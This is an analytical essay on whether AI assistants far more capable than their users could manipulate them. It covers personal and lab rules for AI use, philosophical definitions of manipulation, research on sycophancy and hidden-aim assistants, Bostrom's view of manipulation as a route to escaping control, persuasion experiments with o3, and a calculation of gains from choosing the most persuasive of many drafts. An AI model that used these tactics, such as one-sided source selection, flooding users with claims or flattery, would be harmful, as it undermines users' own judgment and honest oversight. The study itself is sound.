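# Whether AI systems far more capable than their users could manipulate them

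## The worry, and the personal rules for working with AI that it puts in doubt

People who read and write for a living increasingly do both with an AI assistant, a program such as Anthropic's Claude that answers requests in ordinary language. For example, a housing policy researcher who works with one every day might ask it which studies bear on rent control, read its summaries, argue with it about what the studies show, and have it criticise her draft. Much of what she comes to believe about rent control then depends on which studies the program picks, how it summarises them and what objections it raises. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, includes the questions of whether a program far more capable than she is could use that position to manipulate her, and whether she could protect herself if it did.

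The assistant runs on a large language model. Its developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, and then train it further by rewarding the kinds of reply they want. Because they do not write out its behaviour line by line, training can leave tendencies that nobody asked for. One is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. If the researcher shows the assistant a draft with a weak central inference and it praises the draft, that is probably sycophancy. A potentially worse problem is a misaligned system, which pursues aims that its users or developers did not intend and would not accept. A misaligned assistant might offer her a selection of studies that leads to a conclusion useful for a purpose she does not know about. Sycophancy makes her more confident in what she already believes, whereas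 a misaligned assistant could change what she believes, perhaps partly through flattery.

Both tendencies threaten what some writers now call cognitive integrity, a person's continued ability to form and defend judgments through their own reasoning. *Why we turn to AI systems* (2026), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), defines it more fully as the capacity to engage autonomously in processes such as attention, decision-making, critical thinking and emotional regulation, and to act on one's own goals "rather than being steered by external systems". Since nobody grows up free from influence, CFG asks only that influence work through processes a person can in principle notice, weigh against their own goals and contest, and that the influencing system not exploit its superior knowledge of a person's weaknesses to get around their deliberation.

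That definition covers two losses that can occur separately. A researcher who lets the assistant read every regression table for her may forget how to read one. CFG holds that mental capacities, like physical ones, wither when people systematically bypass them, but for this it cites a book chapter on neural plasticity, not a study of people who use AI. Another researcher may read the tables expertly and still be misled because the assistant showed her only the ones that favoured one side.

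Some people have begun to write personal cognitive contracts, which are sets of rules for working with an AI system that are meant to protect or improve their own thinking. Research groups have adopted similar rules for their members. In Columbia University's *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication*, a laboratory head who uses AI agents throughout their own work, especially for coding, asks students to write first drafts without AI and to be ready for the first follow-up question. The reason given is that skills atrophy without use or, worse, never develop. A University at Buffalo laboratory goes further in its *genai policy* (2026), opting out of generative AI for writing, brainstorming, developing methodologies and any other task that takes careful human thought.

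Two documents from 2026 fall between those positions and give more detailed reasons. An AI policy organisation wrote one for its staff. An individual wrote the other, partly in reply, and conceded in passing that its rules would fail against a certain kind of AI.

### GPAI Policy Lab's internal policy

GPAI Policy Lab's *Protecting Cognitive Integrity* is an English translation of rules that the organisation wrote in French and already applies internally. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) Tom David posted it on the web forum LessWrong and asked for criticism. He argues that the organisation's work depends on good reasoning and first-hand understanding of the issues, and that daily use of capable AI could weaken both. He thinks individual willpower will not prevent this, because the damage is subtle, possibly fast, and often unnoticed, so the organisation needs shared, specific norms.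 He says the motivation for the rules combines some empirical evidence with extrapolation and internal discussion, and he defends them on the grounds that too much caution here would do less harm than too little.

One of the four hard restrictions in GPAI Policy Lab's policy is that staff may not delegate value judgments to AI. They can ask how different schools of thought would approach a dilemma, or request arguments for and against a position. They should not ask whether to publish a note or whether a position is morally defensible, and nobody should settle a disagreement by reporting that Claude's answer supported their side. The Lab believes that staff keep their capacity for considered judgment only by exercising it.

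A second restriction is that staff may not turn to AI as the first step in a reasoning or analysis task. They think through their plan and arguments alone, and only then use the assistant to test or rephrase them. This is meant to keep them from thinking mainly within framings they did not produce. The housing researcher, for example, would write down what she expects rent control to do, and why, before typing her first question. The restriction does not cover translation, formatting or searches for material.

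The organisation also rules out using AI at work to manage emotions or professional relationships, or to discuss metaphysics. One reason, it says, is that observers have most often seen "cognitive drift" in such conversations, including "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that form or deepen during exchanges with a chatbot. The other is that these conversations replace ones that colleagues should have had with each other. An employee who has decided what to tell a colleague may ask the assistant for help in putting it diplomatically, but should not ask it whether they are right to feel annoyed.

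The last restriction is to spend no more than 90 minutes with AI on the same high-stakes topic without talking to a human. High-stakes topics include dilemmas, consequential decisions and analyses whose conclusions depend on the initial framing of the question. Two hours of debugging or page layout are fine. GPAI Policy Lab says the known cases of drift begin with long, isolated sessions, and it expects the problem to grow as models become more capable.

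Because a person may not notice their own decline, the policy adds warning signs. Some are for individuals to watch for in themselves:

- difficulty taking a position before consulting AI;
- turning to AI by default before anyone else;
- discomfort with uncertainty or with long stretches of unaided thought;
- a feeling that the assistant always confirms one's intuitions, when no recent exchange has changed one's mind or raised an objection one had not already seen.

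The fourth sign specifically concerns sycophancy. Two more signs apply to teams. Colleagues may start to cite AI as an authority in meetings, or written work may stay as good or improve while its writers become less able to defend it aloud. The second is more informative because a manager who looks only at finished documents would see nothing wrong. A person who notices a sign in themselves stops using AI for the task, resumes the task without it, and speaks to a colleague or manager. Someone who notices a sign in a colleague tells them directly and informally, and a persistent pattern is raised at a team meeting.

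Readers on the forum objected mainly to the policy's specific limits. One described a cycle of drafting, AI criticism and redrafting that could easily run past 90 minutes and still be useful, because it removes obvious flaws before a human reviewer spends time on them. The discussion also included a defence of venting to AI, on the grounds that people often raise a grievance more constructively after airing it to someone uninvolved, and a small team may have no such person. Another commenter follows a stricter rule than the organisation's. He writes every word and every line of code himself, uses AI only to learn details, and checks what he learns against the official documentation. These comments all concern the benefits and drawbacks of rules for working with an assistant that isn't trying to manipulate its user.

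### The metacontract

The second document, *Testing cognitive flourishing* (2026), takes up GPAI Policy Lab's worry and reaches a more hopeful answer. In this post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), a writer who drafts and thinks with Claude a great deal publishes a "metacontract" between "the Model" and "the User" for all their academic projects. It excludes emotions, relationships and personal situations. The company that provides the model has not signed it, and the writer describes the arrangement as one person's practice, adopted unilaterally.

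The author keeps the metacontract in a text file that Claude reads as instructions at the start of each session. Claude does not remember earlier sessions, so a catalogue of verified sources, a log of changes and the user's notes provide continuity.

Like the organisation, the author worries that people will lose skills and that models will be sycophantic. The author thinks each problem makes the other worse, as people become complacent and hand over their thinking while models increasingly agree with them. The author's remedy differs from the earlier policy's. They compare thinking to a muscle, which people protect by avoiding dangerous use and by training it, and they want the collaboration to leave the user reasoning better than before, an aim they call "cognitive flourishing".

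The metacontract permits the AI judgments that the earlier policy bars, on a condition the author calls double judgment. On any matter of substance, each side must either state a considered opinion and open it to challenge, or challenge the other's. If the housing researcher adopted the rule, she could ask Claude whether her conclusion on rent control holds, but she would also have to open her own view to challenge and challenge Claude's. The author hopes to reproduce the rigour people show when they expect an audience to judge them.

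The human asks the first question, makes the first agreement on what the project will deliver, and writes the first draft. The work then proceeds in a loop, with each pass covering one question. For the researcher, a pass would run roughly as follows.

1. She sets a question, and the assistant searches for sources and flags any that look unreliable.
2. The assistant lists what it found and presents one source at a time. She opens each original and confirms that it supports the conclusion the assistant drew from it. Only then does she approve the entry.
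3. The assistant files the approved material in the catalogue for later use.
4. On the first pass, the assistant builds a detailed outline, which she revises or approves. She then writes a draft from the verified material. She may hand the drafting back, but only with some explanation or guidance of her own.
5. The assistant checks the draft against her voice and its audience and proposes edits, which she accepts or rejects. The two then consider whether the project needs new questions.

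Checking sources one at a time guards against a familiar failure, in which a user receives thirty references at once and approves them all unread. To support this, the assistant must label each claim as quoted from a source it has retrieved, recalled from training, or inferred, and must never invent a source, quotation or finding. But the metacontract is less strict than it sounds about the human going first, because the assistant proposes the outline after the human asks the first question and before the human writes the first draft. Under GPAI Policy Lab's corresponding rule, the researcher would work out her plan and arguments before the assistant offered any.

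Other clauses let the assistant help enforce the rules. It may decline to continue if it judges that the user is offloading the thinking. It must then record its reasons in a log, where the user can contest them, and work resumes once the user has corrected the lapse. The author wants the assistant to be stricter when more is at stake. It should flag a concern about a minor point and carry on, but stop if the whole project depends on the point. The user and the assistant may also test each other in small, reversible ways, disclosing the tests promptly. For instance, the assistant might make a deliberately weak claim to see whether the user objects.

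GPAI Policy Lab relies on colleagues to notice when someone's judgment is slipping, while the metacontract relies heavily on the assistant, whose influence it is supposed to check. Its author sees part of this problem and notes that sycophancy could also distort the assistant's refusals, making them too rare or, in a later session, too ready. For that reason, the metacontract requires recorded grounds for refusals. The author also discloses that Claude reworded most of the obligations and the working procedure, while the statement of purpose is almost entirely their own. They wrote the post under the metacontract as a first trial and are fairly confident the experiment is worth running. One person's trial, on the post announcing the method, is not yet evidence that the method protects anyone's thinking, and the author does not claim that it is.

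### The concession

The author argues that people should experiment with AI now and learn to think with it, while the models are "still only marginally better than us" and "probably (fingers crossed) aligned". They add that very smart misaligned AIs could manipulate us in the future. In that case, they write, "I think this policy is cooked", and they would worry even more about other dangers.

The author offers no argument for this, and gives up on the rules only where a system is both misaligned and far more capable than its user. If the housing researcher's assistant becomes far more capable than she is but remains aligned, her main worries are the ones the rules were written for, that she will stop practising her own skills or accept agreement as confirmation. If the assistant is misaligned but no cleverer than she is, it may select studies dishonestly, but she has a fair chance of catching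 this when she opens the originals. The author does not say how large the capability gap, meaning the difference in relevant ability between the system and its user, would have to be.

GPAI Policy Lab also expects the danger to grow with capability, and concludes that organisations should establish their norms early. Its policy does not address an assistant with aims of its own. The metacontract addresses this possibility briefly, but its designer expects the safeguard to stop working when a user would need it most.

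Spelled out, the reasoning behind the concession takes four premises.

1. **Greater capability brings the power to manipulate undetected.** A system far more capable than its user could steer what the user believes or does by getting around their reasoning, and the user would not notice.
2. **Some capable systems may be disposed to use that power.** At least some such systems may have aims that manipulating their users would serve, and may act on them.
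3. **Personal rules depend on what manipulation takes away.** The rules work only if the person applying them can still notice trouble, weigh claims and object, and successful manipulation gets around exactly those abilities.
4. **This could happen soon enough to matter.** Such systems could arrive while people are still relying on rules of this kind, and before better protection exists.

If all four hold, an AI could manipulate someone despite their personal cognitive contract, and the contract would not alert them. This could happen soon enough that they have reason to plan for it.

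Applied to the researcher, the first premise is about what the assistant could do to her, which is a much stronger claim than that it knows more about rent control than she does. A physician knows more about medicine than most patients, but that knowledge alone doesn't enable the physician to make them believe whatever he or she wants. For the premise to hold, general ability must bring power over a particular person, and that power must stay hidden from someone who is looking for it. The premise also relies on a distinction between manipulation and honest persuasion, and philosophers dispute exactly how to define manipulation.

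The second premise is that the assistant has a motive to mislead her, or a machine's equivalent of one. If it could mislead her at will but had no tendency to, she would be in much the same position as a patient with an honest doctor. The premise depends on how training shapes a system's behaviour, and on whether training could produce an assistant that works against the person it serves.

The third premise is about the rules rather than the assistant. Under double judgment, the researcher assesses the assistant's objections, but she does so with judgment that a manipulator would already have influenced. The sign about constant agreement works only if she can tell real disagreement from a show of it. Other rules seem to depend less on her judgment. A clock can measure 90 minutes, and a colleague who has never used the assistant can ask her to defend her conclusion aloud. The premise may therefore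 be truer of some rules than of others, but the concession condemns the whole policy without distinguishing between them.

The fourth premise matters most in practice. If such systems are decades away, the researcher can use her rules for most of her career and leave the harder problem to institutions that have time to prepare for it. If they are a few years away, she may now be forming habits of trust with the predecessors of a system that could exploit those habits. The second and fourth premises are only claims about what may or could happen, so even someone who accepts all four still has to ask how likely those possibilities are.

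## What separates manipulation from persuasion, deception and pressure

Suppose the housing researcher changes her mind about rent control after working with the assistant for a week. The assistant may have manipulated her, or shown her good evidence that she had missed. Her rules would have failed only if it manipulated her, and the change of mind alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

Manipulation is harder to recognise than rational persuasion or coercion. Rational persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative, as when a gunman demands a wallet. Most philosophers think manipulation is neither of these, but they disagree about what it is. The philosopher Robert Noggle reviews their proposals in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). Each proposal fits some cases very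 well but has trouble with others.

### Four philosophical accounts

On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, where a message too faint to notice makes someone buy a drink without deliberating. Noggle thinks real subliminal advertising has almost certainly never worked so well. More importantly, most everyday manipulation doesn't bypass deliberation. A man who exaggerates the advantages of the option he wants his friend to choose is trying to influence her deliberation. Some philosophers therefore widen the definition to include any non-rational influence on a decision, but it then covers too much. Graphic images of the effects of smoking may give a smoker no new information, and a smart suit is little evidence of how an interviewee usually dresses, yet neither is obviously manipulative.

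Massimo Renzo's version avoids some of this trouble. He thinks manipulators use their targets' ability to reason and deliberately interfere with the targets' efforts to respond to the reasons they have. This fits the researcher's situation better than the subliminal advertisement does, because she would keep reading, comparing and arguing.

The trickery account extends the idea of deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief, to other faulty states of mind. In Noggle's 1996 version, a belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago is the standard example, since he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions. The account has more trouble with a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because the parent can give in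 knowing exactly what the teenager wants and without acquiring any false belief. Defenders of the account disagree about whether the state of mind must actually be faulty or the manipulator must think it is.

Nagging is easier to count as manipulation if manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than persuasion and weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear to a patient that refusing a drug would upset the doctor. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms. However, not all manipulation is pressure, because a person can misdirect someone without pressuring them. Most writers who discuss manipulative pressure claim only that some manipulation takes this form. Others define manipulation as trickery or pressure, which covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

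Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, defend a fourth account, that manipulation is hidden influence. They compare two groups of friends. One group parades martinis in front of someone who loves them but shouldn't drink. The other knows that a friend worries about her weight and wants to drink less, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, without telling her why. Susser and colleagues argue that only the second group is manipulative, even though its articles lead to a better decision. A person who knows that others are trying to influence her can take that into account and resist, but the friend who reads the articles can't, because she doesn't know why they were posted.

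Open guilt trips and nagging are the obvious counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that neither is manipulation. They say that the target has been coerced if she cannot resist, and has acted on bad reasons if she can resist but gives in. Many people will find this hard to accept, since guilt trips are among the first things they would call manipulative.

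A different objection, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that hardly anyone understands all the psychological mechanisms that affect their choices. Susser and colleagues answer that people get by on reliable assumptions. A smoker who sees a health warning can assume that a health authority wants to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warning to turn smokers into drinkers, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden. Similarly, when the researcher reads a list of sources from the assistant, she doesn't know how it searched, but she assumes that it chose the studies for their relevance and quality.

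### Definitions for AI systems, and the problem of intent

Susser and colleagues also require that the manipulator intend to hide the influence. This condition is reasonable for people, whose intentions others can often infer from their interests, statements and past behaviour. It is much harder to apply to a language model, because training can make flattery common without any developer intending it, and researchers cannot simply read a model's aims from its internal workings.

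Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, were concerned with manipulation that a system's designers never intended. They do not offer a single definition, but identify four aspects from which one might build a definition:

- **Incentive:** influencing people would increase the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as though it were reasoning or planning about how its influence on people serves some objective.
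- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** people are worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Researchers can look for an incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what during training. With flattery, the assistant's praise makes a person think well of the reply, the person rates it highly, and the rating increases the reward. Because the praise increases the reward by changing the person's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. However, it may never learn to act on the incentive, and a randomly initialised system could in principle behave manipulatively without one.

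Intent distinguishes systematic behaviour from accidents. Carroll and colleagues use the term without making any claim about whether the system has a mind. One method they discuss is to change the consequences of a behaviour and observe whether the system adapts. For example, researchers could give an assistant the same weak draft twice, once from a user who seems to want praise and once from a user who asks for faults. If it praises the draft only for the first user, the praise probably depends on the user's approval and not on the draft. This is some evidence of intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, although they acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure it.

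Harm is also hard to establish because researchers need to know what would have happened without the influence, and which changes in a person's beliefs are bad for them. People will disagree about which changes are bad, especially in politics. Some influences that look manipulative also do good. For example, far more people register as organ donors when the form makes donation the default, partly because changing a default takes effort.

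El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define manipulation by its likely effects rather than by intent. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), they call an AI system's output manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It must do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. And it must be likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making. Rationally persuasive output is also likely to convince users, but it does so with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

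This definition directs attention to the process of influence. Honest persuasion can still end badly, as when someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation, in the view of El-Sayed and colleagues, damages a person's autonomy or cognitive integrity even if the outcome is good. They group the ways an AI system can influence people into six mechanisms and rank them by their risk of harming the decision process:

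- Deception and a lack of transparency carry a higher risk, as do openly manipulative strategies such as fearmongering and gaslighting.
- Human-like features, trust and rapport (which can come from flattery and sycophancy), and changes to the way choices appear, including cherry-picking, carry an intermediate risk.
- Personalisation carries a lower risk, because a system can fit sound arguments to a person's interests, although it can also make manipulation more effective.

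Some philosophers relax the requirement of intent in other ways. Marcia Baron thinks that even a human manipulator need only want to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes manipulation as sometimes hidden but always careless. As Noggle summarises his view, manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons to the target. An assistant trained purely for approval might fit this description, since nothing in that training checks whether its replies give users good reasons.

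AI researchers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on El-Sayed and colleagues' framework but defines manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, which brings back a form of intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats an AI system covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them as the defining feature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence as an open problem.

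### Five cases

These disagreements matter in practice if they lead to different judgments about what an assistant does. Consider five things that could happen to the housing researcher:

1. **One-sided selection.** She asks for the best evidence on rent control. The assistant cites only real studies and summarises them accurately, but leaves out equally good ones that point the other way.
2. **Too many claims.** She asks whether a rent cap would reduce construction. The assistant gives her eighty separate claims in support of its answer, far more than she can check before her deadline.
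3. **Trained flattery.** The assistant praises her weak draft because people rewarded praise during its training.
4. **Open argument.** The assistant tells her that her conclusion is wrong, explains why, and presents the evidence on both sides. It is right, and she changes her mind.
5. **An agreed trick.** She has adopted the metacontract's rule that allows small tests. The assistant plants a deliberately weak claim to see whether she objects, then promptly tells her what it did.

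The table shows whether each of these cases counts as manipulation ("yes") under each definition. The answers for the trickery account rest on the assumption that a state of mind must actually be faulty, whatever the manipulator thinks of it.

| Account | One-sided selection | Too many claims | Trained flattery | Open argument | Agreed trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly understood | No | No | No | No | No |
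| Trickery | Yes | If quantity passes for strength | Yes | No | Yes, but not wrong |
| Pressure | No | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | If intended | If intended and unnoticed | No | No | No |
| Carroll and colleagues | Probably, if systematic | Possibly, if systematic | Probably, if systematic | No | No |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Yes | Probably | Probably | No | Probably not |

The strict version of the bypassing account doesn't help much here. The researcher thinks about what she reads in all five cases, so none of them counts as manipulation under it.

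On most of the other accounts, true statements can manipulate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells another person about real crashes to keep them off a plane. Similarly, the researcher may check every study on a one-sided list and still come away with a false impression of the evidence as a whole. If she had asked for the strongest case against rent control, though, she would expect a one-sided list and could allow for it.

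The second case is less clear, because she could check any one of the eighty claims but not all of them. El-Sayed and colleagues say that an argument in technical terms the audience cannot understand is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. An argument too large to check seems similar, at least if it depends on impressing her with its size. Experimenters can measure this size as claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. But a long answer need not be manipulative. The assistant could identify the three claims its conclusion mainly rests on, and she could spend her time on those.

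The accounts disagree most about trained flattery. It leaves the researcher with a false belief about her draft, so it is trickery by the table's standard. Susser and colleagues require intent, so they would exclude it unless a developer meant to influence her in this way. As a possible compromise, Noggle mentions calling a system manipulative when its designers took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour. That may be a good way to assign blame, but it is less useful to the researcher, because the praise affects her judgment in the same way however careful the developers were.

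The open argument isn't manipulative under any of the accounts, and that doesn't depend on the assistant being right. The assistant would still be persuading her if it argued just as openly for a mistaken view, and it could manipulate her into a correct view by hiding the evidence against it.

The agreed trick shows why consent matters. It briefly deceives her, but Noggle thinks that misdirection in games need not be wrong, and a test she has agreed to resembles a game. Carroll and colleagues hold that people who know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it are being persuaded. She knows that tests will happen, though not which claim is the test. El-Sayed and colleagues don't include consent in their definition, so their answer depends on whether the trick is likely to damage her judgment. Prompt disclosure makes that unlikely. If the assistant never told her, she might build an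 argument on the weak claim, and her agreement to brief, reversible tests wouldn't cover that.

### A working definition, and what persuasion experiments measure

From here on, an AI system manipulates someone when it steers what they believe or do by getting around their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it, in a way they have not knowingly accepted. Steering means pushing someone systematically, whether the system plans to do so or training has made the behaviour common. A single careless omission doesn't count, but consistently selecting one-sided information does. The definition requires neither false statements nor a bad outcome. It includes the flood of claims when the assistant's success depends on her being unable to check them, and excludes the open argument and the agreed trick.

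The working definition also includes trained flattery, so some ordinary assistants already manipulate people in a mild sense. The concession is about something worse, which could be a hidden-aim assistant, one that appears to help the user while steering them towards a goal they have not been told about. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, has categories for both problems, including winning trust by catering excessively to the user and feigning agreement while concealing an objective. The working definition does not require secrecy, since open pressure can exploit a weakness too. The first premise behind the concession adds secrecy, with its claim that the user would not notice.

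Experiments seldom measure manipulation in this sense directly. Researchers typically ask people what they believe before and after a conversation, and compare the change with that in a control group. They often call the result persuasion, but many use that word more broadly than this report does. El-Sayed and colleagues count manipulation as a form of persuasion, and *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it.

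Roughly, the change that such an experiment measures has two parts:

measured change = change due to reasons + change due to manipulation

Suppose two assistants each shift people's support for rent control by 10 points on a 100-point scale. With the first, 9 points may come from good evidence and 1 from flattery, while with the second, 2 come from good evidence and 8 from a misleading selection of facts. Both would get the same score for persuasion. Adding up separate effects like this is a simplification because they can interact, so a flattered reader may examine the next argument less critically.

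A score based on the change in someone's confidence can miss manipulation altogether. If the researcher is 80 per cent confident in a mistaken conclusion, honest criticism might reduce her confidence to 50. A sycophantic assistant that keeps it at 80 produces no measured change, but leaves her 30 points more confident than an honest one would have.

Persuasive power is still evidence about manipulative power, because both draw on many of the same abilities. A system that can work out what someone believes, anticipate their objections and adjust its replies can use those abilities honestly or dishonestly. El-Sayed and colleagues make a similar point about trust, which makes people more receptive to sound arguments and also easier to manipulate. If a system can move people's beliefs about a question by 10 points using only accurate, open argument, it should be able to move them at least that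 far when it may use any method, since it could still choose the honest one. That result wouldn't show how much manipulation would add, or whether the system could move people towards a conclusion that no good arguments support.

Some experiments test for manipulation more directly. Researchers can give a system a hidden objective and measure how far users' beliefs move towards it, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* does, following earlier work. They can also have the system argue for false conclusions, or ask participants afterwards whether they noticed anything wrong. Even these results may describe either attempts at manipulation or their success. Susser and colleagues use "manipulative practices" for the strategies and "manipulation" only for attempts that work. For an AI system, the corresponding measurements are propensity, how often it attempts manipulation, and efficacy, how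 far its attempts change beliefs or behaviour. A system that rarely tries to manipulate anyone may be very good at it when a researcher tells it to, so low propensity is not evidence of low efficacy.

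## Whether greater capability brings greater power over people

The first premise behind the concession is that an AI system far more capable than the housing researcher could steer her beliefs by getting around her reasoning, and that she would not notice. Experiments can test this only for existing systems, so the case for more capable ones has to rest partly on theory. The best-known version of that case comes from 2014.

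In *Superintelligence*, published that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what an AI system would need to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Social manipulation would help the system escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wants.

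Bostrom's framework gives two reasons to expect a superintelligence to be good at influencing people. The first is his definition of the term, which, according to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, covers only systems that outperform people intellectually in nearly every area that matters. Influencing people is surely one of those areas, so a system that was bad at it would hardly qualify. The second is that a system can use one skill to acquire others. If it is good enough at AI research, it could make itself or a successor good at influencing people.

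Neither reason establishes the premise. A definition cannot show that social skill develops along with other abilities. Bostrom himself thinks AI systems might have very different skill profiles, and under the definition, a system that surpassed every mathematician but was mediocre with people would not yet be a superintelligence. The second reason assumes that the system could get enough feedback to learn from. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but finding out whether a conversation changed someone's conclusions may take weeks. Bostrom's superpowers are also relative to other agents, so a system could be better at manipulation than any human and still be unable to manipulate some people, just as the best salesperson still loses sales.

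### What manipulation requires

A system that set out to manipulate the researcher would benefit from several quite different abilities:

- predicting how she in particular will react to a message;
- planning over many conversations, so that a definition she accepts in March supports a conclusion in June;
- controlling what information she sees;
- producing more material than she can check;
- acting through many copies, which might write to her colleagues or supply the second opinion she thinks is independent.

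Prediction and planning are forms of intelligence, but a system's other advantages depend much more on its position and on its being software. An assistant that picks a user's sources controls much of what she sees, however clever it is, and even a mediocre one can write faster than she can read. A brilliant system that she never consults has much less opportunity to influence her. Capability still makes each advantage more useful. For example, it takes skill to leave out a study without leaving an obvious gap.

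*Artificial Influence* adds that AI systems do not tire or lose patience, can contact someone as often as is most effective, and can play roles that people may trust more than they should, such as that of a mental health professional. But it also notes that AI systems have no body language or first-hand experience, and that people often distrust new technologies. These disadvantages would protect the researcher very little, because she is reading about published studies, which doesn't require body language, and she already trusts the assistant enough to use it.

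In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game to test whether steering a person requires understanding her well enough to predict her. A persuader tried to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. Two particular facts would lead the target to the persuader's favourite, but a target who learned everything would choose a different proposal, so the persuader had to reveal the right facts and withhold others. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, while in the rest the persuader had to ask.

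The first target was a simple program that chose strictly according to its assigned preferences and gave no information unless asked. When the persuader couldn't see those preferences, OpenAI's o3 model succeeded in 6 per cent of games and human persuaders in 29 per cent. When the preferences were visible, o3 succeeded in 65 per cent and humans in 22 per cent. So o3 could use information about a target's preferences when it was provided, but was bad at finding it out. It asked fewer questions than the humans and revealed about twice as many facts.

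This weakness mattered much less against people. Moore and colleagues replaced the program with human targets who played the same role. When the targets' preferences were hidden, o3 succeeded in 51 per cent of games and human persuaders in 34 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. o3 did this even though it asked, on average, less than one question every two games. In a further experiment, targets acted on their own values. o3 won 43 per cent of games when it knew nothing about those values and 94 per cent when it could see the target's survey answers, while humans won 37 and 54 per cent.

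The results with human targets are fairly weak evidence. Moore and colleagues had to exclude more than half of the games, which left between 18 and 62 in each condition. Many targets also benefited from being persuaded, because some proposals suited both sides. And o3 dates from April 2025, so its failure against the program is weak evidence about current models. Still, the experiments make it doubtful that a persuader needs a deep understanding of its target. People volunteered what they wanted, tolerated long lists of facts, and may have gone along with the persuader when doing so seemed harmless to them. The researcher cannot reveal as little as the program did, because an assistant needs to know what she is working on to help her with it.

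### Chess, and noughts and crosses

Even a large advantage in all these abilities would not guarantee success, because its value depends on the game. Under the standard formula for chess ratings, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about 91 per cent of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should take about 99 per cent. A competent club player who faces a grandmaster loses almost every time and often can't say which move was the mistake. Noughts and crosses, by contrast, is small enough that a child can learn a complete defence and draw with anyone.

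Some of the researcher's work resembles noughts and crosses, where a player can learn a complete defence. If the assistant quotes a sentence from a study, she can open the study and check that the sentence is there, and a more capable assistant cannot change what she finds unless it also controls what her screen displays. Other parts are more like chess. She cannot learn a complete defence for deciding which of two hundred studies deserve the most weight, or whether to frame rent control as a question about construction or about eviction. A capable manipulator would quote accurately and influence those decisions instead.

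A user could also stop using the assistant. That would end its direct influence over her, but she would lose its help. People write personal cognitive contracts because they want to keep that help, so they care about whether they can resist manipulation while still using the assistant.

Influence also differs from both games because people do not play perfectly, so a manipulator has to know how they actually behave. *Artificial Influence* gives an example from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and compete for territory. Researchers at Meta trained an agent for a version without negotiation by having it play against itself. It exceeded human performance in the two-player game but did extremely badly among programs trained on human play. Meta's later system, Cicero, predicted what human players intended and wrote its messages accordingly, and it came first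 in an eight-game tournament against 21 people. Strategic strength alone had not been enough, and modelling human behaviour accounted for much of the improvement. However, Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear winner, and its players expect to be lied to.

### How much choosing the best message helps

An AI system can write many candidate replies and send the one it predicts will be most persuasive. We can roughly calculate how much this would help.

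Suppose the assistant drafts several messages to the researcher about rent control, and the amounts by which they would shift her view follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the assistant knew every message's effect in advance, it would send the one that would shift her view most. On average, that message's effect would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 drafts, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000.

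But the assistant has to rely on predictions. Let r be the correlation between the predicted and actual effects, which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are worthless. If both follow normal distributions and are related linearly, a message that looks k standard deviations better than average will on average turn out to be only r × k standard deviations better. So:

expected gain = (standard deviations above the mean for the best of n) × r × σ

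For example, if σ is 1 percentage point and r is 0.3, the best of 1,000 messages gains 3.2 × 0.3 × 1, or about 1 point, over an average message. The table shows the gain in percentage points for other values.

| Messages drafted | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

An assistant that writes ten drafts would roughly double its gain by writing a thousand instead, or by doubling r. With r at 0.3, even a million drafts would gain only about 1.5 points, so the main limit is how well the assistant can predict which messages will persuade.

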